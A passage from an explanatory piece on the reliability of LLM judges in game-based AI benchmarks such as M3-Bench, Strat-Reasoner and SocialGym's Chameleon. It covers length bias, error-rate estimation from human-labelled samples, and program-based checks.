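For written reasoning, however, the judge in M3-Bench does set the scores, rating each explanation on qualities such as modelling the opponent and updating beliefs. These ratings contribute to the study's main finding, that reasoning models "overthink" and "undercommunicate". In the hardest games, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale averaged 94.0 for reasoning, 78.2 for actions and 58.0 for communication. The gap may be real, but a judge that favours long answers could also produce it by giving long explanations high marks. As with the graded poker notes, a detailed account of an opponent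 could earn a high mark even if it were false.

Human-labelled samples address the problem most directly because they show the judge's error rates. They need to include plenty of mismatches, which the published pair from Strat-Reasoner does not, and the labellers should not see the judge's scores. The samples also need to be fairly large. If a judge passes 60 of 100 labelled mismatches, its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In the earlier example, where the raw pass rate was 80%, the true share of matches could then be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. With 1,000 labelled mismatches, that range would narrow to about 53% to 61%, not counting uncertainty in the other rates.

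When the target is an action or a fixed fact, researchers can use a program instead of a judge. In SocialGym's version of Chameleon, a program checks whether players who know the secret word give it away in their clues. He, Zhou and Sap also had a judge rate secret-keeping, and its ratings of the ten models correlated with outside tests of theory of mind and privacy in much the same way as the program's measure did. The judge was useful for games without a simple scoring rule, and the program provided a check on its ratings. If a program scored the predicted moves in Strat-Reasoner, the judge would be needed for little more than comparing intents.
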